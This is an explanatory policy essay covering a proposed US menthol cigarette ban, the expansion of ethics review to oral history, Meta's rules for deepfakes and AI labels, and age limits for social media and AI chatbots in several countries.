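Another lawsuit in 2024 failed to force the FDA to act, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposed ban in January 2025. There is still no federal ban, although some states, including Massachusetts and California, have banned menthol cigarettes. *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, May 2026) reported that the FDA was loosening its rules for new vapes and nicotine pouches, which could bring hundreds more to market.

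That change could slightly weaken the case for a menthol ban. Levy and colleagues had assumed that fewer smokers would switch to vaping each year. When they dropped that assumption, their estimate of deaths averted fell from 654,000 to 520,000, because more menthol smokers would have stopped smoking even without a ban.

Most of the case for a menthol ban would have been the same if Congress had never banned clove. Menthol would still make smoking easier to start, and the estimated number of deaths would hardly change. Only Indonesia's complaint depended entirely on the clove ban. The 2009 act mainly helped the case by establishing that a flavour's appeal to children is reason enough to ban it, and by leaving menthol as the only exception.

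### Smuggling, policing and Black smokers

Opponents of the ban argued that it would create an illegal market. The experts in the 2021 study expected about 6.5% of menthol smokers to buy illegal menthol cigarettes after a ban. The FDA thought a national ban would cause much less smuggling than local bans, since smokers couldn't drive to the next city to buy menthols. But under a national ban, people who insist on menthol could buy only from illegal sellers, so its effect on smuggling is hard to predict from local bans.

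Some law enforcement and civil rights organisations worried that police would use a ban as an excuse to harass Black people. Several of these groups had received money from the tobacco industry, which is a reason to examine their argument carefully but not to dismiss it. The FDA answered that its rule wouldn't prohibit anyone from possessing or smoking menthol cigarettes, and that state and local police have no power to enforce the federal act.

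That resolves the simplest version of the worry, but it doesn't fully address the possibility that officers would use state or local laws, for instance against people selling untaxed cigarettes on the street. The FDA acknowledged this concern and asked for suggestions.

Supporters and opponents of a ban also disagree about what fairness to Black smokers requires. Opponents say a ban would single out the cigarettes most Black smokers prefer while leaving most white smokers' brands alone. Supporters answer that the exemption already treats Black smokers unequally by leaving them with the flavour that makes quitting hardest. In the 2011 simulation, African Americans accounted for 92,000 to 238,000 of the deaths averted, or roughly a third.

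Both sides appeal to equal treatment, so that principle doesn't settle the matter. Neither concern is frivolous, but the health estimates favour supporters of a ban unless it leads to a lot of smuggling or abusive policing.

### Canada and the European Union

Canadian provinces began banning menthol cigarettes in 2015, and a national ban followed in 2017. A year after Ontario's ban, a survey of smokers there found that 24% of daily menthol smokers had quit, compared with 14% of people who smoked ordinary cigarettes. Smokers of ordinary cigarettes are a useful comparison because the ban didn't affect their brands, although menthol smokers may have differed from them in other ways.

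According to Medical Xpress (2022), Geoffrey Fong, who leads an international project evaluating tobacco policies, estimated that up to 1.3 million Americans would quit smoking if a US menthol ban had the same effect as Canada's. That is roughly 7% of the country's approximately 18.5 million menthol smokers.

The Canadian results support only part of the 2021 simulation. The experts had expected about 10 extra people in every 100 to give up tobacco and another 10 to switch to products such as e-cigarettes. The first number is fairly close to what happened in Canada, but studies in Ontario found no increase in menthol smokers' use of e-cigarettes or in shops' sales of them. If American smokers behaved like Canadian ones, the benefit would be smaller than in the simulation but still substantial.

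Smuggling appears to have been modest. Nova Scotia authorities made only a few small seizures of menthol cigarettes in the first year and none after that. Some Canadians kept smoking menthol, and 55% of those who bought it after the bans said they got it from First Nations reserves, which were generally exempt. Others tried to flavour ordinary cigarettes themselves. The share of Ontario's daily menthol smokers who had tried products such as flavour cards or drops rose from 4% before the ban to 12.5% a year later.

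Researchers haven't found that the bans in Canada or the European Union led to biased policing either, according to The Examination. This is only mildly reassuring about the United States, where policing is different and menthol is much more popular among Black smokers than among white ones. Menthol also had only about 5% of the Canadian market, so fewer people had a reason to resist the ban or evade it.

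On this evidence, a US menthol ban would probably be a principled extension of the clove ban. The reason for banning clove applies at least as strongly to menthol, and Canada's experience suggests the rule would work without the severe side effects Congress feared.

The European Union also gave menthol special treatment at first. Its 2014 tobacco directive banned flavoured cigarettes from 2016 but allowed flavours with at least 3% of sales, including menthol, until May 2020. The delay addressed much the same worry about established smokers that Congress had in 2009. Because the European exemption had an end date, tobacco companies would have needed a new law to keep menthol on sale. The American exemption had none, so health groups there needed a new rule to remove menthol.

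## Ethics review, from medical experiments to oral history

In the United States, a scientist who wants to test a new drug on people usually needs permission from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs a study's risks and checks how the researchers will obtain consent. Since at least the mid-1990s, boards have increasingly wanted historians to get permission for interviews too, according to Linda Shopes's *Oral History, Human Subjects, and Institutional Review Boards*.

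Ethics review spread from medical experiments to less risky fields such as oral history mostly because officials wrote a definition for medicine that also covered a lot of ordinary conversation. The a fortiori argument can't explain this extension, because an interview is usually much less dangerous than an experimental drug.

### One definition for every field

The federal government began requiring ethics review before the most famous scandal. In 1963 a cancer researcher injected cancer cells into 22 patients at a Brooklyn hospital without explaining the experiment or asking for their consent. In February 1966, the Surgeon General announced that the Public Health Service would fund research on people only if the researcher's colleagues had reviewed it.

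The historian Zachary Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, used government archives to trace how the policy came to cover the social sciences. Dael Wolfle, who helped write the recommendation behind the policy, later said that he and his colleagues had never meant it to cover surveys. But James Shannon, who ran the National Institutes of Health, thought the real trouble came from "the behavioral scientist who probes into the sex life of an insecure person". In December 1966 the Public Health Service extended the policy to the behavioural and social sciences. Sociologists objected that local committees might be incompetent or biased. The anthropologist Margaret Mead thought the idea was absurd, because anthropologists had informants, not subjects.

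In 1972 a reporter revealed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had observed syphilis in 399 Black men for forty years without offering them treatment. Congress held hearings, mostly about medicine and behaviour modification, and in 1974 passed the National Research Act, which required review boards for "biomedical and behavioral research". A few weeks earlier, the federal health department had rushed out its own regulations because it feared that Congress would give oversight of research to a new agency. Those regulations covered all the research on people that the department funded, in any field.

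The act also created a national commission, which wrote the Belmont Report (1979). The report's three principles are respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires researchers to limit harm and weigh it against the benefits; and justice, which requires a fair choice of who bears the risks. All three also apply outside medicine, since sociologists, for example, can deceive the people they study too.

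The commission also had to distinguish medical research from ordinary treatment. It defined research as a formal investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and a human subject as, roughly, anyone a researcher gets data from by interacting with them. These definitions work well for telling a drug trial from a prescription, but they also cover a political scientist who asks shopkeepers how they vote. A sociologist on the staff pointed out that the commission was applying the rules to kinds of research it hadn't examined.

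### Exemptions that didn't last

By 1979 officials inside the health department agreed that most social research should be exempt but disagreed about the wording. The regulations they issued in 1981 required review only for research the department funded. A survey or interview study was exempt unless it met all three of these conditions: the records identified people, disclosure could damage them legally or financially, and the questions concerned sensitive behaviour such as drug use or sex. The American Sociological Association told its members to "take heart".

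The restriction to department-funded research was the first to weaken. The regulations required each university to assure the government in writing that it would follow them. A few months after the compromise, the department began distributing model assurances that encouraged universities to apply the same standards to research it hadn't funded. By 1985, according to the head of Harvard's review board, most universities had signed one.

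Consistency is a decent argument for treating funded and unfunded studies of similar risk alike, since an interview that could ruin somebody's life can do the same harm whoever paid for it. The argument doesn't extend to treating interviews like drug trials.

The government then rewrote the exemption as part of the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations for its agencies. The 1991 version dropped the condition about sensitive behaviour and added damage to a person's reputation to the list of harms. Suppose a historian with federal funding records a retired miner, by name, explaining why he crossed a picket line decades ago. Under the 1981 version, the interview was probably exempt, because the story was unlikely to put him in court or cost him money. After 1991 it could need review, because his neighbours might think less of him.

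Schrag counts 28 words deleted and two added. The committee held no public hearings, and the most prominent critic of the earlier rules, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, had died in 1984. This fits Volokh's point that small steps can succeed because few people bother to oppose them.

In 1995, the federal office in charge of the rules advised that researchers shouldn't decide for themselves whether their work was exempt from board review. They now had to ask the board or another designated authority.

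Boards also had reasons to be cautious. Approving one terrible study can endanger a whole university's funding, while needlessly delaying an interview mostly harms the historian. Federal regulators briefly halted most federally funded research on people at Duke University's medical centre in 1999 and at Johns Hopkins in 2001, where a healthy volunteer had died in an asthma study.

The assurances increased this risk. Kelly (2024) explains in *Reporting to OHRP* that a university could tick a box to apply the Common Rule to all its non-exempt research on people, whatever the funding. Ticking it gave the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), where Kelly works, authority to investigate research that the government hadn't paid for. She writes that universities are often surprised to learn this.

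Schrag gives more weight to officials guarding their territory, and to a sincere concern for privacy, than to consistency pressure. Some demand for privacy rules would have existed without medical review, since a congressman was already complaining about personality tests in 1965. The medical rule seems to have mattered mainly because it supplied a ready-made tool. People who worried about questionnaires probably wouldn't have invented a committee to approve every study in advance. The department's lawyers suggested lighter rules to protect confidentiality. Health officials replied that no alternative could provide all the protections of board review, although they gave no examples of a board protecting anyone in a survey.

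### What boards cost and what they prevented

In 1975 MIT's board told a political scientist that he couldn't interview activists who were breaking the law to resist school desegregation in Boston, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. The American Association of University Professors later described a board that told a linguist studying a preliterate tribe to have the tribe's members read and sign a consent form.

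A group at the University of Illinois called this trend "mission creep" in a 2005 white paper. A university announcement said mission creep was threatening academic freedom and restricting research. The term is close to "scope creep", but the group put more emphasis on boards' workload, which it thought had grown beyond what they could handle well. It blamed unclear definitions, the application of federal rules to unfunded research, and exaggerated precautions against lawsuits and shutdowns. C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues made the same case in "Mission Creep in the IRB World" (*Science*, 2006), and argued that the system rewarded boards more for good paperwork than for thinking hard about ethics.

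If the white paper is right about workload, reviewing harmless interviews can make medical research more dangerous, because boards have less time for the studies that might kill someone. Donald Chalkley, a federal official, made the same objection in 1974. In the notation for a fortiori arguments, extending review to interviews raises c for interviews and lowers e for medical research.

*Regulating Creativity*, a 2007 law review article, observes that universities have bureaucracies for everything from accounting to fire codes, but only the review board can directly stop, delay or change research. Washington Monthly's *What Are Institutional Review Boards and Why Should We Care?* (2013) summarises the broader charge in Schrag's book *Ethical Imperialism* that boards scare social scientists away from hard-hitting work. Such an effect is difficult to measure because studies that are never proposed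 leave no record.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, from 2016, argues that the exempt category suits the vast majority of social and behavioural studies, and that boards cause delays by using it too little. If so, some of the problem was how boards applied the rule rather than its wording.

The best early data on harm come from a survey that the national commission ordered in 1976. Of 2,039 research projects of all kinds, three (about 0.15%) had a reported breach of confidentiality that harmed or embarrassed someone. Of 729 behavioural projects, four (about 0.5%) had reports of harmful effects. These figures include only reported harms, so they could be too low.

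Charles McCarthy, the official who oversaw the 1981 regulations, argued that documented abuses were rare because review was working. The commission's survey can't rule that out. But in 1979, officials in his own department noted that most of the department's own surveys went ahead without board review, and that they had found no evidence of adverse consequences. These unreviewed surveys offer a better comparison than the commission's survey, although it isn't clear how hard anyone had looked for harm. The evidence suggests that review of ordinary surveys prevented little harm, mainly because such surveys posed little risk.

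### Harm from talking

Some cases are serious despite the low averages. In the 1960s the sociologist Laud Humphreys watched men having sex in public toilets, traced many of them through their car licence plates, and later interviewed some at home while concealing why he had chosen them. Sex between men was a crime in nearly every state, so they could have lost their families, jobs or freedom if their identities had leaked. Consent can also be doubtful when the researcher doesn't lie. A student may find it hard to refuse a questionnaire from the professor who marks her essays, and a prisoner may think that cooperating will help him get parole.

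Oral history can expose people too. Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries about the conflict in Northern Ireland and promised to keep each recording secret until the speaker died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of British police, and courts ordered the college to hand over several. So MIT's board had identified a real danger in 1975, even if banning the interviews was a bad response. A useful reviewer would have asked whether the researcher could keep the interviews confidential.

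Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's board, proposed exempting research on legally competent people from advance review unless it involved deceit, intrusion on the person, or the withholding of resources they normally had or needed. Under this rule, a board would have reviewed Humphreys's study but not a frank interview with a consenting adult. He accepted that some interviews would cause humiliation or worse, but thought a free society had to tolerate this, as it does with journalism.

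The formula has two weaknesses. A prisoner can be legally competent and still under pressure, and a consenting adult may not realise that a court can obtain the interview tapes. But the formula sorts studies by what the researcher does to people, which fits the purpose of review boards much better than sorting them by whether their findings are generalisable.

### Taking oral history out

The government changed course in January 2017, when it published the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Federal Register. The rule aimed to protect people better while reducing burden, delay and ambiguity. Its definition of research now excludes scholarly and journalistic work that focuses "directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". The rule gives oral history, journalism, biography, literary criticism, legal research and historical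 scholarship as examples.

Schrag called this a great victory for free speech in *United States of America Frees Oral History* (Academe Blog, 2017) and noted that the wording was broader than in the government's 2015 proposal. The revised rule took effect in January 2019 after two delays, although the Oral History Association reported that three parts, including the new definition of research, could go ahead earlier.

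This restored some consistency between historians and journalists without relaxing anything for drug trials, so it differs from levelling down. To justify treating historical work and drug trials differently, HHS, the health department, explained in draft guidance in 2018 that a biographer may set out to show that someone doesn't deserve a good reputation. A rule that requires researchers to minimise the risk to their subjects makes no sense for that work. This directly answers the hidden premise of an a fortiori argument, because the objection is that the rule would work badly in the new case, whatever the risk.

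The exclusion still doesn't match risk well. HHS says that ethnography, in which researchers study a community by talking to its members and observing them, remains covered because it aims to draw conclusions about the group. An oral historian and an ethnographer could ask the same police officer the same questions about beatings at his station, and only the ethnographer might need the board's approval, even though the risk to the officer would be the same. The ethnographer might also have a good reason to damage his reputation. The commission adopted the word "generalizable" to separate research from medical treatment, and HHS now uses it to separate ethnographic interviews from oral history interviews.

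For people whose work remained covered, the revision mostly widened the exemptions. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* explains that officials dropped a broader set of proposed exclusions after commenters complained that the exclusions would cause confusion. One of the wider exemptions applies to identifiable and sensitive interviews with adults if a board checks the privacy and confidentiality protections. This resembles the lighter rule the department's lawyers had suggested in 1979 and addresses the main danger of an interview without subjecting every question to full review.

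It is hard to tell how much difference the exclusion has made. Schrag said in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* that several institutions, including his own, had acknowledged before the rule that oral history didn't need review, so the rule partly confirmed a change already under way. He also said the rule gave scholars who were still covered little protection from arbitrary decisions, because the government had dropped a proposal to make every institution offer an appeal.

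Another part of the revision requires many studies at multiple sites to use a single review board. Studies since 2018 have found that this requirement often shifted or increased the burden it was meant to reduce, according to *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*. Those findings mainly concern medical research, so they aren't evidence that the oral history exclusion failed, though they are a reason not to assume that a rule written to reduce paperwork has done so.

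Universities can also interpret the exclusion cautiously. The University of Illinois' *Scholarly and journalistic activities*, a page from its research protection office, says that the work must be "solely" for the excluded purpose, a word that appears in neither the regulation's exclusion nor the HHS draft guidance. This may only be a reminder that historians who also want to generalise need to ask the board, but it could discourage people whose projects combine the two aims.

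The tick box outlasted the old definition. The government announced in 2017 that it intended to remove the box, but Kelly reported in 2024 that it was still on the form. OHRP again sought to delete it in a 2025 supporting statement for the *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, which then covered 12,533 active assurances. OHRP explained that it had waited so that institutions could coordinate with state legislatures. Without the box, OHRP would lose its authority over the unfunded research, but a university could still apply the federal rules to all its researchers as its own policy.

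## Meta's rules on manipulated media

In January 2020, Facebook (now Meta) began removing some deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI. In 2024 it stopped removing videos merely for being deepfakes and started labelling a much wider range of AI-made material. The wider scope was easier to accept because labelling is a lighter penalty than removal.

### The 2020 rule

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) reproduces the company's wording. Facebook would remove a video if it met both of these conditions:

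- Someone had edited or synthesised it, beyond adjusting its clarity or quality, in ways that an average person wouldn't notice and that would probably mislead people into thinking its subject "said words that they did not actually say".
- AI or machine learning had merged, replaced or superimposed content on the video so that it looked authentic.

Meta's rule did not cover audio recordings or photographs, and it also excluded videos of people doing things they had never done. It left out ordinary editing, such as cutting a speech to drop words or change their order, and exempted parody and satire.

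The new rule wouldn't have removed a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that users shared on Facebook in 2019, because it wasn't a deepfake. Someone had edited the video to make her seem to slur her words. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reports that Facebook later admitted it had been too slow to limit the video's spread.

The company had reasons for limiting the rule this way. In the *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020), its policy chief told Congress that the rule was for "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". Meta later explained that in 2020 it had considered fake speech the most misleading kind of video and the easiest to detect reliably. According to *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game* (Newcomb, 2020), Facebook also wanted to show regulators that it was acting before that year's presidential election.

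Facebook already had a milder remedy for nearly all the fakes that its severe but narrow rule didn't cover. Independent fact-checkers could rate a photo or video as false, and Facebook would then show it to fewer people and put a warning over it.

### The looped video of Biden

The Oversight Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about what to leave up or take down. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but may reject its policy recommendations.

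In October 2022, President Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter. He placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that repeated the moment his hand touched her, with a caption calling him a "sick pedophile". Another user reported the post, and Meta left it up.

In the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), the members agreed that Meta had applied its rule correctly. The clip showed Biden doing something, not saying something, and its maker hadn't used AI. Most members also thought the looping was too obvious to pass for authentic footage. But they called the rule itself incoherent, and rejected three of the distinctions it relied on:

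- **Saying and doing.** The Board doubted that Meta's 2020 reason for singling out speech still held, since people now had much better tools for faking actions.
- **Video and audio.** A fake recording can contain fewer clues than a fake video, so the Board thought it could be "as or more misleading". (A listener can't notice, for instance, that somebody's lips are out of time with the words.)
- **AI and ordinary editing.** Most phones can edit video, and the experts whom the Board consulted thought that fakes made without AI were still more common and not necessarily less misleading. Meta also couldn't reliably tell the two apart at scale.

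In the Oversight Board's press statement, co-chair Michael McConnell said the failure to cover audio was perhaps the most worrying gap. This is an a fortiori argument that rules covering video should also cover audio because audio is riskier. The Board gave a plausible reason to think audio is riskier but offered no measurement, and fake video can persuade people in ways that sound alone can't.

The Board thought a coherent rule would in principle cover photographs, but advised Meta to leave them out for the time being. There were so many photographs that Meta might label only a small portion of the fakes, and users might then assume the unlabelled ones were real. In an earlier case about COVID-19 misinformation, Meta had also given the Board evidence that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many of them. Labelling photographs might therefore have weakened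 the labels on video and audio too. In the notation for a fortiori arguments, the Board expected e, the share of harm prevented, to fall as the rule expanded.

The Board also objected to the reason Meta gave for the rule, which was that manipulated media could mislead people. Under the human rights standards the Board uses, that isn't enough to restrict speech. Political opponents constantly accuse each other of misleading the public, and satirists alter pictures for a joke. Meta's reason had the problem Schauer called excess breadth, because it already covered a great deal that nobody wanted removed. The Board asked Meta to name the harms it was trying to prevent, such as interference with voting, and to label manipulated media instead of removing it unless it broke another rule.

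### A wider rule with a lighter penalty

Meta accepted all three recommendations in April 2024, according to its *Altered Video of President Biden*. It would start putting a "Made with AI" label on video, audio and images in May, and would stop removing videos under the 2020 rule in July. It could add a more prominent label if a fake was particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. Its other rules, such as those against bullying and voter interference, would still apply to fakes, as they did to everything else.

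A milder remedy can justify a wider rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that removing a fake prevents 90% of its harm but has a downside of 30 units, because Meta will sometimes delete satire or genuine footage by mistake. Labelling prevents only 20% of the harm but has a downside of 2 units. For a fake that would do 100 units of harm, removal has a net benefit of 60 units and labelling 18. For one that would do 20 units of harm, removal has a net loss of 12, while labelling still has a net benefit of 2. A company that only removes fakes should therefore limit its rule to the worst ones, whereas a company that labels them can reasonably cover much less harmful ones too.

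The same numbers show that removal was the better remedy for the most harmful fakes, and Meta replaced it with labels. The change extended the rules to audio and images but levelled them down for the AI videos of fake speech that the company had been removing since 2020. Meta could have kept removal for the worst cases and added labels for the rest. Some Board members had wanted even the Biden clip removed, because they thought a label couldn't prevent the harm from a video that seemed to be evidence of a serious crime.

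Labels also do little when the harm doesn't depend on anyone being fooled. The Oversight Board's *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes* describes psychological harm that falls mostly on women and girls, and a woman whose face appears in a sexualized deepfake gains little from a note saying it's fake. That is a good reason for outright prohibitions, such as the EU's ban on AI sexual imagery made without consent.

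Consistency pressure contributed to the 2024 extension. Meta agreed that its rule was too narrow and that fake actions mattered as much as fake words. But it had begun its own review in spring 2023, before the Board ruled, because AI tools were improving quickly. It consulted more than 120 outside groups and experts and surveyed over 23,000 people in 13 countries. Of those surveyed, 82% wanted warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they didn't say. That result is weaker support for a wide rule than it seems, because the 2020 rule already covered that kind of fake.

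Consistency doesn't explain why Meta included photographs against the Board's advice. Meta probably did so because the rule had become easy to enforce for them. Companies that make image generators had started to embed hidden data in their pictures, and Meta's systems could read it.

### Real photographs with AI labels

Photographers soon complained that Instagram, which Meta also owns, was labeling their real pictures "Made with AI". Editing software such as Photoshop could add the same hidden data when someone used an AI tool to remove a small blemish. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a photograph he had taken at a basketball game decades earlier.

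In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that people had only edited with AI, but kept it in plain view for pictures that AI had generated entirely.

This was a small case of scope creep. The label was meant to help people avoid deception, and removing a speck of dust from a photo of a basketball game deceives nobody about the game. The mistake came from tying the label to the technique instead of the harm, which the Board had criticised in the 2020 rule. It was fairly easy to correct. Under a removal rule, the same mistake would have taken genuine photographs off the site. But the correction made the label vaguer, and a user who sees "AI info" can't tell without tapping whether a picture was generated or only retouched.

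### Who gets a label

Meta now has three labels:

| Label | What it covers | How Meta applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Info | AI-made or AI-edited content | Automatically for still images with the hidden data; for video and audio, if the person posting says so |
| High Risk | Any digital fake that is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important | Only after review by Meta's policy staff |
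| High Risk AI | The same, with reliable signs that someone used AI | Only after review by Meta's policy staff |

The automatic system works only for still images, the one medium the Board had suggested leaving out. For audio, which worried McConnell most, Meta relies on users to disclose that they are posting a fake, which someone trying to rig an election won't do.

Fact-checkers might have caught some of what the labels missed, and Meta had cited its network of nearly 100 fact-checking organisations as part of its 2024 approach. In January 2025, it announced that it was ending the programme in the United States and moving to Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. It kept fact-checkers in other countries. The US change mattered especially for fakes made with ordinary editing, because fact-checkers could rate any fake, however it was made, and rating it false reduced its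 reach. None of Meta's three labels automatically reduces a post's reach, although people who try to share a High Risk post may see a warning first.

The Board has since spent much of its time on fakes that Meta should have labelled but didn't. In June 2025 it ruled on a two-minute audio clip of two Iraqi Kurdish politicians apparently planning to rig an election. A news outlet with about four million Facebook followers had posted the clip less than two weeks before the vote. Meta labelled three other posts with the same audio but not the outlet's, partly because it feared labelling posts that were debunking the clip. The Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* calls the uneven treatment "incoherent and unjustifiable".

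Meta then changed its guidance. According to Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), it now looks for identical copies of a High Risk fake and labels them too, unless the post clearly condemns or debunks the fake. That exception seems right, because a caption that says "this is fake" already gives the warning the label would give, which is a good reason to treat that post differently from the other copies.

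In the next case, someone had used ordinary editing to add chants of "Duterte!" to footage of a Serbian protest, so that it looked like a Dutch rally for the former Philippine president. The Oversight Board left the video up but said in *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* (November 2025) that it should have had a High Risk label. In its reply, *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta declined to explain the labels further in its public rules but promised its staff more detailed guidance.

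In March 2026 the Board considered a fake video of Israeli buildings in ruins, posted during the 2025 war with Iran. The video had over 700,000 views and six users had reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board selected the case. Meta said that by then it was too late for a label to be relevant. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* concludes that a system so dependent on self-disclosure and occasional staff review can't keep up with AI-generated content. The Board made seven recommendations, including applying High Risk labels much more often and creating separate rules for AI content.

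Meta replied in May that it would not write separate rules and was still assessing whether it could apply High Risk labels more often, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board. Mansour noted that some earlier recommendations had stayed under assessment for more than two years. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, argued for a lower threshold, under which Meta would label any fake with a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That would widen the rule again, although Meta's main difficulty so far has been applying the threshold it already has.

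### The case the first rule was written for

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted what appeared to be an AI video of a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. She had never said this. Meta would probably have had to remove the video under its 2020 rule, because it was a fairly realistic deepfake with invented speech. But a wider rule had since replaced that one, and under it Meta left the video up and decided that it didn't need a label.

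The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, from September 2026, orders Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees. Most members thought the misinformation alone called only for a High Risk AI label. One minority thought a plain AI Info label would do. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few labels.

On the same day, the Board overturned Meta's decision in a second case, about a women's health campaigner. An AI video showed her exercising and giving diet advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company had left the video up because its bullying policy didn't protect people against fabricated conduct. The Board had found much the same gap between fabricated speech and fabricated conduct in the manipulated media rule in 2024. Constantin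 (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases. Bell (2026) took the headline *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* from the Board's verdict on the rules.

The Oversight Board hasn't gone back to favouring removal in general. In *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), a majority left up an AI video of a Buddhist monk asking for support on a peace march. The account's profile disclosed that it was an AI narrator, but the Board said the video itself should have had an AI Info label. A minority thought the disclaimers were too easy to miss and wanted the video removed.

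### Do labels change what people believe?

The case for wide labelling depends on labels doing some good, and experiments have been only moderately encouraging. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift.

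That is less bad for Meta than it sounds. An argument for paying athletes can be good whoever wrote it, so readers have no strong reason to discount it because of its author. A video of a councillor is evidence only if it's real, so a label marking it as fake should matter much more.

A British experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) did find an effect on belief. Researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 3,861 adults a news article about a proposed policy. People who saw an AI label thought the article was less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much and were no more worried about online misinformation in general.

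The wording of a label matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews earlier research, distinguishes labels that describe how someone made a post from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with those posts. Meta's AI Info label describes only origin. Its High Risk labels, which say that someone may have altered the content "to seem real", are closer to a warning, but Meta uses them much less.

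*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe saw true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. Labels on the AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims, as intended, but also made them doubt true claims that had AI images. Most worryingly, the labels made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, which had no label.

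This is close to what the Board had feared about photographs in 2024, and it is a problem for any broad rule that is weakly enforced. If Meta labels a few fake videos and misses thousands, the labels may protect people from those few but make the rest more believable. The benefit of widening the rule depends heavily on how many fakes Meta can find, and for video and audio it still relies mostly on the people who post them to disclose them.

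## Age limits, from social media to AI chatbots

In December 2025, Australia began requiring large social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Britain, Canada and New Zealand have since proposed similar limits, each alongside new rules for AI chatbots. Of the four countries, only New Zealand has proposed the same age limit for social media and chatbots, even though a chatbot that will hold a sexual conversation with a twelve-year-old seems clearly riskier than Instagram.

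### Australia's two sets of rules

The Australian limit covers platforms where people interact with one another, so it leaves out a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. Separate industry codes cover AI companions, which are chatbots people use for friendship, emotional support or romance.

eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that the codes deal with material that the national film and game ratings would restrict to adults. This is mainly pornography, extreme violence and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. If a chatbot is highly likely to produce such material for under-18s, including sexually explicit conversation, its operator must check users' ages. If the risk is lower, the operator can instead stop the chatbot from producing the material.

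The industry's drafts didn't extend these rules to companions built into social media and messaging apps. eSafety objected in June 2025, and the final codes cover those companions. Consistency was sensible here, because a sexual conversation is no safer for a child inside a messaging app.

The chatbot rules followed from the adults-only rating for pornography rather than from the social media limit. They took effect on 9 March 2026, three months after the limit, but eSafety had told the industry to start writing the codes in July 2024, before Parliament passed the limit. In eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compared sexualised companions to "other forms of online pornography".

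The codes seem to have had some effect. In October 2025 eSafety sent formal questions to the companion services Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had meaningful age checks, and all except Character.AI failed to direct users to crisis support when they mentioned self-harm. Character.AI has since introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Nomi promised better checks, and Chai now requires a paid subscription (a crude age check, since fewer children than adults have a bank card).

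### Britain, Canada and New Zealand

On 15 June 2026, the British government announced a social media ban for under-16s and a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) describes these as chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay. Children could still use other chatbots, but those would have to restrict similar intimate functions for under-18s.

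The government put its social media regulations before Parliament on 8 December, with a start date of 26 May 2027. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), they apply to platforms where users see other users' content, with an infinite feed or certain other features that keep people engaged. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't meet that description. *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told MPs the ban on romantic AI companions for under-18s would also start in May.

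Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, contains a new Digital Safety Act. The act would set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on designated social media services but no general minimum age for chatbots. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) summarises the definition of a chatbot service, which has five parts. The AI system must:

- communicate over the internet;
- be open to the public through a website or app;
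- give adaptive, human-like responses in conversation;
- be able to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship over several exchanges or sessions;
- produce responses that its developer or operator hasn't fully determined in advance.

This probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, since the test is what a system can do rather than what its maker intended. The duties would apply only to services that have enough users or that the cabinet designates.

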